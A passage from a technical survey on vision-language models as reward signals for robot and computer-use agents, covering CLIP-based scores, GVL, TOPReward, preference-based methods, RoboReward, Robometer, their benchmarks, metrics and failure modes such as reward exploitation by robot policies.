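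Zhou and colleagues trained CLIP further on 500 Meta-World images from several viewpoints, so that its vectors depended less on the camera. They also split each task into subtasks and projected the image and text vectors onto the direction from start to goal, much as goal-baseline regularisation does. They estimated a background score from the first 10,000 steps and passed later scores through a function that stays near zero below that level. Without this function, an agent can collect small rewards indefinitely for doing nothing useful. On eight tasks, the resulting policies did about as well as policies trained on the benchmark's handwritten rewards. However, the method needs a success signal and a target image for each subtask, which they collected by hand in the main experiments.

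Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues use the first frame of the attempt as the baseline, so they need no second caption. Their score is

Φ(s) = 0.7 × sim(image, goal caption) − 0.3 × sim(image, first image)

They tested it on frames from six successful simulated attempts, at 0, 33, 66 and 100 per cent completion. The score rose in 13 of the 18 steps between stages, compared with 12 for the best pipelines that described each frame in words. That difference is too small to matter, but CLIP was 400 times faster. The score rose at every step in only two of the six attempts. It worked well for opening a drawer but was noisier when the important objects were small, as in putting a peg into a hole. The second term is also flawed because any visible change from the first frame, including knocking the mug over, raises the score.

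In the training experiments, the CLIP score supplemented a handwritten dense reward. A four-legged robot trained with both learned to reach a target faster and more reliably than one trained with the handwritten reward alone. This shows that CLIP can add useful guidance, but not that it could have taught the task by itself.

Outside robotics, CLIP rewards often do something closer to CLIP's original task of matching captions to pictures. *Constrained Look-ahead Guidance for Interference-Aware Flow Editing* (2026), a method for editing images from written instructions, uses CLIP to score the predicted result. One option compares the change in the image with the change in the caption:

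r = cos(E(edited image) − E(source image), E(target caption) − E(source caption))

where E is the matching CLIP encoder. Like goal-baseline regularisation, this concentrates on the difference between the starting point and the goal, but it measures that difference in the images as well as the captions.

*Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses CLIP as part of the reward for a model that plays a character in a video. The model writes a description of what the video shows, and CLIP compares it with sampled frames. In one version, the reward is the similarity to the best-matching frame, so a description can score well by fitting a single moment. Another version scores each sentence against its own best-matching frames and averages the results, so an invented detail in one sentence should lower the reward even if the rest is accurate.

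## Asking a vision–language model about success, progress or preference

An engineer can ask a generative VLM about success, progress or preference. Each question produces a different kind of answer, which a program has to turn into a reward.

### Asking whether the task is complete

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues introduced the yes-or-no form in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023). They gave a VLM a short video clip and a question such as "Did the robot successfully insert the small gear?" The answer can be converted into a reward of 1 for yes or 0 for no.

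Their model, a version of Flamingo with three billion parameters, did not work zero-shot. On everyday videos filmed by people wearing cameras, it got 50 per cent of the answers right, the same as guessing. Four examples in the prompt raised this to 52 per cent, and fine-tuning on labelled clips raised it to 62 per cent. They used fine-tuned versions for all their main results.

Each clip had eight frames, one per second, so a long attempt needed several questions and a rule for combining the answers. For gear tasks, an attempt counted as a success if the answer was no for the first clip and yes for the last. For household tasks defined by what the agent does, a yes for any clip was enough. Under the household rule, a failed attempt is more likely to pass the more clips it has. If a model wrongly answers yes for 5 per cent of clips, and its errors are independent, a failed attempt with ten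 clips has a 40 per cent chance of passing.

Fine-tuned Flamingo coped well with changes in the scene. When Du, Konyushkova and colleagues switched to a camera behind the gears, its accuracy at recognising an inserted large gear fell from 95 to 90 per cent, while that of a conventional image classifier trained for that one task fell from 99 to 51 per cent. On new household tasks, Flamingo reached only 59 per cent, and the conventional model was no better than chance. The researchers also used Flamingo's answers to choose which demonstrations a robot should imitate, and the resulting policies succeeded in 55 to 75 per cent of trials. They did not use the answers as rewards during trial-and-error learning, and they note that running a large VLM during training takes a lot of computation.

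Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, later asked a newer model the yes-or-no question without fine-tuning it. The videos showed a simulated two-armed robot attempting six tasks, and about half of the attempts succeeded. The model's answers were 62 per cent accurate, or 63 per cent when it reasoned in writing first.

They report a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.73 for the plain question. These figures cannot both be right, because half the attempts were successful and the model would have had to answer "yes" more times than there were attempts. The two were probably swapped, which would fit the accuracy and their remark that the model tended to answer "failure". If so, the model missed about two thirds of the successes, and a policy trained on its answers would often get no reward for doing the task correctly.

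### Asking for percentages

Ma, Hejna and colleagues compared the yes-or-no question with their own method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), which asks about progress. They found that the obvious approach, showing the model the frames in order and asking for a completion percentage for each, produced steadily rising numbers whatever happened in the video. They suspect that models learn to rely on frame order because their training videos are always in order.

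GVL therefore shuffles the frames. The prompt gives the task and the first frame, labelled as 0 per cent complete, followed by the other frames in random order. The model describes each of these frames and estimates its completion percentage, and a program puts the percentages back in the original order. The prompt has to identify the first frame because many videos make as much sense played backwards. Without that label, the model could not tell a drawer opening from a drawer closing.

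One query covers a whole attempt, cut down to 30 frames, and the model can take its earlier answers into account as it writes later ones. With a separate query for each frame, the scores had almost no relation to the order of events.

GVL was less reliable on harder tasks. On 250 tasks for a real two-armed robot, such as folding a dress, the median correlation between the percentages and the true order was 0.12. Adding one example with the correct percentages to the prompt raised the median to 0.37. Videos of people doing the same tasks also helped as examples.

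To train policies, Ma, Hejna and colleagues used the percentages to weight steps in human demonstrations. If v is the progress score, the step from frame k to frame k + 1 gets the weight

w = exp(β(vₖ₊₁ − vₖ))

where β sets how strongly progress counts. The policy then imitates steps that made progress more closely than steps that didn't. On seven real tasks, with ten trials each, weighting improved the results on four, made no difference on one and made two worse. The two that got worse were opening a drawer and removing gears, where the overhead camera did not show the progress clearly.

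### Value-order correlation and the clock problem

Ma, Hejna and colleagues measured the quality of GVL's scores with value-order correlation, or VOC. It is the rank correlation between the scores and the order of the frames. With n frames and no tied scores,

VOC = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between frame i's position in time and its position when the frames are sorted by score. Suppose five frames get scores of 0, 20, 60, 40 and 100. The third and fourth are in the wrong order, so each has a d of 1, and VOC is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A VOC of 1 means the scores always rise, and −1 means they always fall.

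The measure makes sense for expert demonstrations, which mostly move steadily towards the goal. But a program that ignores the images and outputs t/T for frame t of T would also get a perfect VOC of 1. It would score any five-frame video 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent, even if the robot drops the mug or the instruction was to open a drawer. These scores would be useless as a reward, because every action would earn the same amount.

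Shuffling the frames prevents the model from using a frame's position in the prompt to judge progress. VOC was about as high for failed attempts as for successful ones without shuffling, but usually lower for failed attempts with it, so Ma, Hejna and colleagues could use VOC to detect success. Counting an attempt as successful when its VOC was above 0.5 gave 71 per cent accuracy on the simulated tasks, compared with 62 per cent for the yes-or-no question on the same tasks. They also paired videos of 13 tasks with each of the 13 descriptions. For nine tasks, VOC was highest with the correct description, and the model often refused to score a video that didn't match the description.

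Correct scores can still have a low VOC. If a robot drops the mug and picks it up again, its real progress falls and then rises. Wiping and stirring repeat the same motions, so their frames have no unique order. A bad camera view also lowers VOC. GVL's VOC averaged 0.74 on the robot dataset RT-1 but −0.01 on another, DROID, where the arm or the objects were hidden in many of the low-scoring videos.

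### Reading the probability of "True"

TOPReward scores the video so far with log p("True") instead of having the model write a number. A progress curve requires a separate pass through the model for each chosen moment, but each pass only has to produce one probability. Chen, Harrison and colleagues compared TOPReward with GVL on 33 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot recordings from many laboratories. The table gives the average VOC.

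| Model | GVL | TOPReward |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | −0.019 | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.218 | 0.874 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.572 | 0.430 |

The TOPReward paper suggests that GVL did badly with the open models, Molmo and Qwen, because it requires a model to follow a complicated format and write accurate numbers. The paper also tests whether Google's chat format could explain TOPReward's lower result with Gemini, by adding a chat format to the open models' prompts. With this change, TOPReward's average VOC fell from 0.945 to 0.500 for Qwen and from 0.652 to 0.523 for Molmo on part of the paper's own benchmark. This makes the explanation plausible, but Gemini could not be tested without the format.

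TOPReward shows the frames in order, so its score could again reflect elapsed time rather than progress. A model that gave "True" a higher probability just because the video was longer would have a perfect VOC. To check for this, Chen, Harrison and colleagues scored 150 successful videos with the right instruction and then with instructions from other tasks. A score that depended only on elapsed time would have been the same both times, but the average fell from −1.68 to −5.04, equivalent to the probability of "True" falling from about 19 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

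In a second test, they scored final videos from 20 tasks against all 20 instructions and rescaled the resulting table so that each row and column added up to 1. The correct pairs averaged 0.42, compared with 0.05 for guessing and 0.15 for Robometer, the trained reward model.

These tests show that the score depends on the instruction, but a model might do well on them mainly by recognising objects. A harder test would keep the objects and change only the relation, for example by pairing the instruction "put the mug beside the machine" with a video of a mug being placed under it. An earlier version of TOPReward, which measured the probability the model assigned to the words of the instruction given the video, seems to have relied mainly on recognising objects. The researchers suspect that an apple in view made the word "apple" probable, whether or not the robot had peeled it.

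The progress curves rescale each attempt's scores to run from 0 to 1, which hides failure. An attempt that rises from −6 to −5 and one that rises from −4 to −0.5 both end at 1, although the model gives "True" a probability of less than 1 per cent at the end of the first and about 61 per cent at the end of the second. Rescaling also requires the lowest and highest scores of the whole attempt, so it can't supply rewards while the robot is still acting.

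Chen, Harrison and colleagues instead detect success by combining two measures. One is how much the gap between log p("True") and log p("False") grows from the start of the video to the end. The other is the gap between log p("Yes") and log p("No") when the prompt asks directly whether the robot completed the task. On 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 94 per cent of the time with Qwen3-VL-8B, and 96.5 per cent with a larger Qwen model. The figure for GVL was 73 per cent.

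Zero-shot success detection has therefore improved greatly since Flamingo, although TOPReward has done less well in other researchers' tests. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no reward also has to choose a cut-off between success and failure, and the 94 per cent figure gives no indication of where to put it.

Like GVL, TOPReward has mainly helped robots imitate demonstrations. Weighting steps by the rise in score improved results on all six real tasks tested, for example from 7 to 10 successes out of 10 at placing a doll in a box. The robot learned from a fixed set of human demonstrations, so it could not search for behaviour that the model wrongly scored highly.

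### Asking which image is better

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, used a VLM's preferences to train policies by trial and error. Their method works in a loop:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and the system stores the camera images.
2. At regular intervals, the system picks random pairs of stored images. It asks the VLM what each image shows and whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal.
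3. A second prompt contains the VLM's answer and asks for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no clear difference.
4. The labels train a small reward network with the same preference loss as Motif, except that the system discards pairs labelled −1.
5. The network recalculates the rewards for all stored experience, and the policy continues learning.

The network scores every step, so the VLM only has to make the comparisons. Wang, Sun and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 comparisons for each Meta-World task, but only 500 for folding a cloth because of limits on their use of GPT-4V.

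The researchers tested seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling it. On six tasks, their policies did at least as well as policies trained on comparisons made with the benchmark's handwritten reward. Their policies did better at sweeping a cube into a hole. The researchers suspect this is because the handwritten reward also encourages grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

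Preferences also worked better than scores from the same VLM. When asked to rate single images of the drawer from 0 to 1, the VLM seems to have given mostly zeros, and the reward network learned to predict zero everywhere. When comparing two images, the VLM can still pick the one with the drawer slightly further open. Its choices were less accurate when the images were similar, but on every task it was right more often than wrong.

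The experimental setup was easier for the VLM than a real table would be. In the Meta-World tasks, Wang, Sun and colleagues made the robot transparent so it would not block the view, moved the camera to centre the object and started the gripper near it. The policy received exact positions from the simulator.

### Rewarding changes instead of states

RL-VLM-F gives each image one score, which assumes that all states can be ranked from worst to best. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, show where this fails. Suppose an agent must keep moving clockwise around a ring with positions A, B and C. To reward every correct move with a higher score, the scores would need to satisfy

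r(A) < r(B) < r(C) < r(A)

which is impossible. Their method trains a second network that looks at two images and estimates the probability that one is better than the other. During training, it compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier. The reward is

R = ½ r(sₜ) + ½ d(sₜ, sₜ₋₁₆)

where r is the ordinary score, and d is 1 for an improvement, −1 for a setback and 0 if the network is unsure. The network makes each comparison in both orders, and d is 0 unless the two answers agree. On the ring, the agent learned the task from relative rewards but not from ordinary scores.

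VLM-AR3L and RL-VLM-F both reached 100 per cent success on six simpler tasks. On four Minecraft tasks, VLM-AR3L did better:

| Task | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L |
|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 53% | 85% |
| Milk a cow | 50% | 95% |
| Shear a sheep | 47% | 70% |
| Hunt a cow | 29% | 52% |

These results are averages over three training runs, and each run's best saved policy was tested in only five attempts. RL-VLM-F's results varied widely. The VLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash, correctly labelled 76 to 82 per cent of Minecraft image pairs. Using a trained network for the comparisons took about one-twentieth as many queries as asking the VLM during every attempt.

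The relative term depends on the direction of a change but not its size, so a robot might be able to exploit it. If the robot opens a drawer slowly over 100 steps and then lets it snap shut, it gets a d of 1 for most of those steps and −1 for only about 16. Repeating this gives more reward from the relative term than leaving the drawer open, which gives none. The ordinary score discourages this, because it should stay high while the drawer is open.

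### Combining preferences with reward code

*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) adds a reward written as code to one learned from a VLM's preferences. The VLM compares short clips instead of single images, and it also receives pictures of the starting scene and the goal. It estimates how important each frame is, which helps the reward network assign credit to the right moments.

The same preferences help choose the reward code. A language model writes four candidate rewards at a time, and CoRe keeps the one that agrees most often with the VLM's choices, whereas Eureka would have to train a policy with each candidate. In Ni and colleagues' example of hammering a nail, choosing rewards by how far the nail went in could produce a policy that hit it with the handle, while the VLM's preferences favoured using the head. CoRe still needs more than a written goal, because it uses a measure of task completion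 to choose its first reward.

On seven Meta-World tasks, CoRe's average success rate was 99.0 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent for Eureka, 56.8 per cent for RL-VLM-F and 99.3 per cent for the benchmark's handwritten dense rewards. The code alone averaged about 83 per cent and the learned reward alone about 59, so CoRe needed both parts. It used 500 comparisons per task, a tenth as many as RL-VLM-F. The VLM also chose correctly more often with clips than with images, picking the better clip 51.5 per cent of the time and the better image 41.6 per cent. In both cases it was wrong about 15 per cent of the time and gave no preference in the rest.

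The 2026 papers report different results for RL-VLM-F. On sweeping a cube into a hole, Ni and colleagues report 58 per cent success and Chen, Chen and colleagues report 100 per cent, both using Gemini 2.0 Flash. One likely reason is that Ni and colleagues report the final policy's success rate, while Chen, Chen and colleagues report that of the best policy saved during training. Identifying the best policy requires an independent measure of success.

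### What each answer leaves out

The questions also differ in how much computation they require. Suppose training consists of 1,000 attempts of 500 steps each, about the length of Ni and colleagues' Meta-World runs.

| Question | Number of queries | Contents of each query |
|---|---|---|
| Success, once per attempt | 1,000 | One video |
| GVL, once per attempt | 1,000 | 30 frames, with a written answer for each |
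| TOPReward, at 15 moments per attempt | 15,000 | The video so far, with one probability to read |
| RL-VLM-F | 5,000 comparisons, with two prompts each | Two images |
| CoRe | 500 comparisons | Two short clips, a starting image and a goal image |

A yes-or-no answer from the model is easy to obtain but gives a sparse reward. The reward is 0 whether the mug is one centimetre off the tray or on the floor. If the model says yes too early, while the gripper is still holding the mug, the agent receives a reward for an unfinished task.

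GVL's percentages can distinguish those failures. But the model sees the other frames when it assigns each percentage, so 60 per cent in one attempt may not mean the same as 60 per cent in another. TOPReward's raw scores are easier to compare between attempts, but they measure how confident the model is that the task is complete, so the score for a half-finished task may not fall halfway between the scores at the start and the end.

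A preference between two images doesn't indicate whether either shows a success. If the policy has never got the mug onto the tray, the VLM will still label some failures as better than others, and the policy will learn to produce the best failures. The VLM also gives the same label whether one image is slightly or much better than the other, so the reward network has to infer the size of the difference from many comparisons.

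Preferences also leave the overall level of the reward undetermined. Adding a constant c to every score changes nothing in the preference formula:

exp(r₁ + c) / [exp(r₁ + c) + exp(r₂ + c)] = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

The constant makes no difference when every attempt has the same length, but it does when finishing the task ends the attempt. With γ at 0.99, adding 0.5 to the reward at each step adds about 9 to the return of an attempt that finishes in 20 steps, and 50 to one that never finishes. Two reward networks that match all of the VLM's choices could therefore train one policy to put the mug down and another to hold it above the tray forever.

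## Vision–language models trained to reward robots

A general VLM has no fixed scale for scoring robot videos, so the same attempt can get different scores depending on how the engineer words the question. Researchers can teach it a scale by fine-tuning it on many videos labeled with the correct scores, adjusting its parameters until its scores are close to the labels.

Training a reward model requires low-scoring examples as well as high-scoring ones, but robot datasets contain few failures. Open X-Embodiment has about a million demonstrations from real robots, nearly all of them successful. A model trained only on successful demonstrations could give every video the top score without making any errors in training. Developers of reward models therefore put much of their effort into finding failed attempts or constructing substitutes, which they call negatives.

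### Making failures out of successes

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to score a complete attempt from 1 to 5. They chose this scale after experiments on three simulated tasks, where policies learned faster from a model that estimated progress than from one that judged only success or failure. A continuous scale worked about as well, but people find five levels easier to apply consistently. The last column below applies the levels to the mug task.

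| Score | Final state | "Put the mug under the coffee machine" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No relevant change | The robot moved a spoon |
| 2 | A small change towards the goal | The mug is slightly closer to the machine |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet | The mug is beside the machine |
| 4 | One minor requirement unmet | The mug is on the tray, but the gripper is still holding it |
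| 5 | All requirements met | The mug is on the tray and the gripper has let go |

The videos came from Open X-Embodiment and RoboArena. Lee and colleagues took up to 1,200 successful demonstrations from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment. RoboArena is a project in which people test robot policies on tasks they choose and score each attempt from 0 to 100. It includes many real failures, but all involve the same type of robot.

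To get failures from the successful videos, Lee and colleagues kept each video and changed the command. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success for that command, but it deserves a 1 for "clean the pot on the stove". They call this "inverse-HER", after Andrychowicz and colleagues' Hindsight Experience Replay, which relabels failed attempts as successes at a different goal. The process has four steps:

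1. GPT-5 mini receives one frame per second of the video and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. It plans four new commands for which the same video would deserve scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4.
3. A small language model, Qwen3, writes out the commands.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the commands and scores against the video. If they are inconsistent, the process starts again.

Lee and colleagues also kept the original command and cut the video short at an early, middle or late point. A video that ends with the mug in mid-air shows only partial progress. They used GPT-5 mini to check these scores too.

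The resulting dataset has 45,072 training examples, 6,232 validation examples and 2,831 test examples, and no task description appears in more than one set. Lee and colleagues used the training examples to fine-tune two sizes of the VLM Qwen3-VL, producing RoboReward 4B and RoboReward 8B. The labelling process is too slow to provide rewards while a policy is learning, but the fine-tuned models can score a video in one pass.

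### Mean absolute error on the benchmark

The test examples form a benchmark called RoboRewardBench. One person checked each example, and Lee and colleagues discarded those whose score didn't fit the video. They measure a model's accuracy by its mean absolute error:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

where rᵢ is the correct score for attempt i, r̂ᵢ is the model's score and N is the number of attempts. If the correct scores for three attempts are 5, 3 and 1, and the model gives 5, 4 and 3, the errors are 0, 1 and 2 and the MAE is 1. If all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an MAE of 1.2.

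The ranking covers 22 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | MAE, whole benchmark | MAE, RoboArena videos |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, without fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, without fine-tuning | 1.032 | 0.929 |

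Fine-tuning improved both sizes of Qwen3-VL, and the larger one narrowly beat every general model. It also beat Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained on robot data.

GPT-5 mini's second place is less impressive because the model helped create the test. It planned the altered commands and rejected examples whose scores it judged incorrect. The people who checked the examples could also see its explanation for each score, which may have influenced them. The RoboReward models had a similar advantage because they were trained on labels from the same process.

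The RoboArena videos are a more independent test because people gave the original scores. On those videos, RoboReward 8B still came first, but GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than the non-fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B. RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 test videos but has little effect on the overall result, which is an equally weighted average over 23 source datasets.

Accuracy also varies between datasets. On Stanford HYDRA, which includes making coffee with a machine, RoboReward 8B came eighth with an MAE of 0.890, compared with 0.495 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

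The newest general models in the published ranking date from December 2025. Google has since released Gemini Robotics-ER 2 and, according to Liang, Lin and colleagues, lists success detection as one of the model's specialities.

MAE treats all errors of the same size alike. Scoring a 4 as a 5 adds as much to the MAE as scoring a 1 as a 2, but the first error may do more harm in training because the policy gets the top score for an unfinished task.

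### Training without the negatives

Lee and colleagues also trained the 4B model without some of the constructed negatives.

| Training data for the 4B model | MAE, whole benchmark | MAE, RoboArena videos |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without shortened videos or altered commands | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Fine-tuning without constructed negatives made the model worse than the original Qwen3-VL 4B, which had an MAE of 1.032. This makes sense because every Open X-Embodiment video in that training set had a score of 5, so the model could learn to give a 5 to any video that looked like it came from an Open X-Embodiment laboratory.

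The constructed negatives made almost no difference on the RoboArena videos, possibly because the model had already trained on thousands of RoboArena attempts, including real failures. The large improvement was on test examples made the same way as the training negatives. The experiment therefore shows that negatives are necessary, but not how well constructed negatives prepare a model for real failures on an unfamiliar robot.

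Both kinds of constructed negative also omit many kinds of failure, such as a mug slipping from the gripper or being knocked over. In an altered-command example, the robot competently performs a different task from the one described. In a shortened video, it performs the right task but doesn't finish.

### Robometer's three losses

Real failures are hard to use for training because they are hard to score. If a robot lifts the mug, drops it and then pushes it towards the machine, there is no obvious completion percentage for each frame. It is much easier to judge that a successful attempt at the same task was better. Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues) therefore combines progress scores for successful attempts with comparisons that can include failed ones.

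During training, Robometer receives an instruction and two videos, each reduced to eight frames. The equal lengths prevent it from using a video's length as a clue to its quality. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_progress + L_preference + L_success

**Progress.** In a successful video with T frames, frame t has a target of t/T, so the fourth frame of eight has a target of 0.5. The model divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and predicts a probability for each. If two neighbouring bins have centres at 0.45 and 0.55, a target of 0.48 becomes 70 per cent for the first and 30 per cent for the second. The loss for a frame is

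−Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

where qᵢ is the target probability for bin i and pᵢ is the predicted one. When Robometer is used as a reward, the progress score is the average of the bin centres, weighted by their predicted probabilities. The score for a frame depends only on that frame and earlier ones, so it is available while the robot is still acting.

**Preference.** Robometer also predicts the probability that the first of two videos shows the better attempt. For pairs with a clear winner, the loss is the same as Motif's. But Motif's reward model scores its two inputs separately, while Robometer processes both videos together and can compare them directly. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues switched Robometer to separate scores, Kendall's tau on unseen scenes fell from 0.64 to 0.33.

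**Success.** For each frame of the first video, the model predicts whether the task is complete. Most frames show an unfinished task, so the model could do well by always predicting "unfinished". To prevent this, the loss gives extra weight to the rarer finished frames.

The success and progress targets both depend on knowing when the task was completed, but the robot operators often kept recording for a while afterwards. The researchers therefore watched ten videos from each source and set a cut-off, typically at 80 to 95 per cent of the video's length. They used sources with very irregular endings only for comparisons.

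### Rewound videos and wrong instructions

With a target of t/T, a model could learn to estimate elapsed time and ignore the robot. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues counter this by playing part of a successful video forwards and then backwards. In a rewound video of the mug task, the arm carries the mug towards the machine and then takes it away again, so the progress targets might be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. To predict the drop in progress, the model has to respond to the mug's position. In the comparison, the ordinary video counts as better than the rewound one.

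A second kind of pair combines videos of different tasks, such as placing a mug under a machine and opening a drawer. The training program picks one of their instructions at random. The video that matches the instruction counts as better, and the other gets a progress target of 0 throughout. In half of these pairs, both videos come from the same dataset, which makes it harder for the model to identify the matching video by the room or the type of robot.

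The third kind compares real attempts of different quality at the same task, usually a success and a failure. The failed attempt doesn't need a score for each frame.

### Kendall's tau and the ablations

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. For n attempts, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. If C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders, then

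τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose a model gives 0.9 to a successful attempt, 0.5 to a partly successful one and 0.6 to a failure. It ranks two of the three pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. In the version that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues use, a tie counts as neither correct nor incorrect, so a model that gave 5 to the successful and partly successful attempts and 2 to the failure would get a τ of 2/3.

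To test the training method, Robometer's developers trained one version without preferences and another with preferences but without failed attempts. The table gives results on the unseen scenes. The third column is the correlation between progress scores and time in successful videos, and the last column is the average difference in final score between successes and failures.

| Training | Kendall's tau | Correlation with time | Success minus failure |
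|---|---|---|---|
| Progress without preferences | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Preferences added | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Failed attempts added | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.32 |

The first version followed successful attempts almost perfectly but gave successes and failures nearly the same final scores. Preferences improved the ranking even without failed attempts, and adding failed attempts improved it further. The success loss also helped a little, as tau was 0.60 without it.

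Another experiment removed one kind of pair at a time. Tau fell to 0.48 without rewound videos, to 0.56 without pairs from different tasks, and to 0.585 without pairs of recorded attempts of different quality. Rewinding was therefore the most useful, although it needs no new recordings, perhaps partly because it can use more data. Any successful video can be rewound, while recorded failures come from only a few sources, and most of those in the training data are simulated.

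Robometer's training method also did better than RoboReward's on the same data. When trained only on RoboReward's examples, Robometer reached a tau of 0.55 on the unseen scenes, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward 4B and 0.47 for RoboReward 8B. RoboReward's five levels put it at a disadvantage here because they produce more ties. But even on RoboReward's own benchmark, which uses those levels, a version of Robometer trained on the same examples had a lower MAE than RoboReward 4B (0.75 versus 0.845).

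Robometer is also much better at comparing attempts than a general VLM prompted in the style of RL-VLM-F. Given two attempts of different quality, Robometer picked the better one 82.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini was given only the last frame of each video, which accounts for some of the difference.

Robometer still depends on a clear instruction. During a successful attempt at making coffee, its progress score stalled or fell when the instruction was just to make coffee, but kept rising when the instruction listed the steps. The eight frames it sees can also miss a brief but important event in a long task, and a camera can't show how firmly the gripper is holding a mug.

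### The case for recording real failures

Tian and colleagues argue that rewound videos and other constructed negatives can't replace real failures, because they don't show the mistakes policies make when controlling a robot. They compared three reward models with human judges on 723 RoboArena tasks, with two to six attempts each. The models were ReWiND, which trains on rewound videos; GVL with GPT-5; and Robo-Dopamine, a VLM fine-tuned to estimate progress.

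They then tested whether examples of failure could improve GVL's rankings, without any further training. They added three kinds of information to its prompt, one after another:

- **Text.** A language model summarised the RoboArena evaluators' comments about how attempts at the task had failed. This made little or no difference.
- **Video frames.** Frames from real failures accompanied the descriptions. Agreement with human rankings rose by about 8 per cent on simple tasks such as picking, placing and pushing, but not on harder ones such as using tools.
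- **A score for each frame.** GVL scored pairs of attempts ten times, and the researchers kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as people had. The scores for the worse attempt became part of the example. This raised agreement by about 10 per cent even on pouring and tool use.

The failure examples came from the same tasks as the test videos. The gains therefore show that GVL can use information about how a particular task goes wrong, but not that examples of failure at one task improve its evaluation of another.

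The experiment also doesn't measure false positives directly, although Tian and colleagues conclude that the models reward failures too generously. Agreement between rankings depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 20 points to every attempt would leave a model's ranking unchanged, but more failures might pass a success threshold. Their evidence comes from individual videos. In one, the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising while nuts spilled outside the plate. In another, the robot dropped a whiteboard wiper, and GVL lowered its score sharply only after receiving an example with a score for each frame.

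One objection is that cameras miss forces and other information needed to judge an attempt. Tian and colleagues reply that people can judge these videos accurately without it. Another objection is that a model could report its uncertainty instead of being trained on costly failures. They answer that measuring how often a model wrongly rewards failures requires failures to test it on. This is a strong argument for at least a test set of real failures, though it could be much smaller than a training set.

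They want companies and laboratories to publish the failures that occur in ordinary testing, in a common format, instead of discarding them. They also support generating failures in simulators to supplement real ones. Robometer's results support using both, since real failures improved its rankings even when training already included rewound videos.

### Newer models and tests of recovery

Developers have since found more ways to teach models about setbacks. According to Liang, Lin and colleagues, World Value Models extends the rewinding idea by also repeating frames, which teaches the model to keep its score level when the robot stalls. DenseReward uses simulated attempts that include failures and recoveries, and ReTVL learns from comparisons around moments when a robot retries. ProcVLM first lists the remaining actions and then estimates progress. SOLE-R1 also reasons in writing before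 giving a score.

Other recent models use simpler training data. *Dream2Reward* (2026) trains a reward model from successful demonstrations. *RoboJev* (2026) presents an openly available success detector trained on attempts labelled as successes or failures, including converted RoboReward data. Its developers have not tested it as a reward for training policies.

Newer benchmarks include more of the situations that constructed negatives miss. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes recordings of two-armed robots on 15 simulated and 20 real tasks. Some of these start with the same kind of error and continue in one of three ways: the robot carries on without correcting the error, corrects it and then continues, or tries to correct it, fails and continues anyway. A good reward model should raise its score after a successful correction, but not just because the robot has tried to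 make one.

Liu, Du and colleagues found that models that followed forward progress well could still respond poorly when a robot undid its work. Even models that connected the instruction to the scene well had trouble recognising successful corrections. Liang, Lin and colleagues compared 27 evaluators on 1,117 real robot videos and found a similar weakness in RoboReward, which was good at filtering completed attempts but the worst at detecting lost progress. RoboReward's training would explain this, because each example has one score for the final state and none for earlier moments.

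## Judging tasks done on web pages and computers

Some agents operate computers and phones, clicking and typing to book flights, edit files or change settings. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed general-purpose judges for such agents. The judge usually receives the user's request, the list of actions and the last screenshot. It writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict of success or failure.

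Pan and colleagues compared two designs. In one, GPT-4V judged the screenshot directly. In the other, a small VLM described the screenshot and a language model judged the description, much as in the text-based methods for games. The VLM didn't receive the user's request, because including it made the VLM more likely to describe relevant details that weren't on the page.

On Android phone tasks, both designs agreed with human judges about 90 per cent of the time. On WebArena, a set of working copies of websites with a handwritten test for each task, the best judge agreed with the tests 82 per cent of the time. A judge that always answered "failure" would have agreed about 85 per cent of the time, because the agent completed only about 15 per cent of the tasks.

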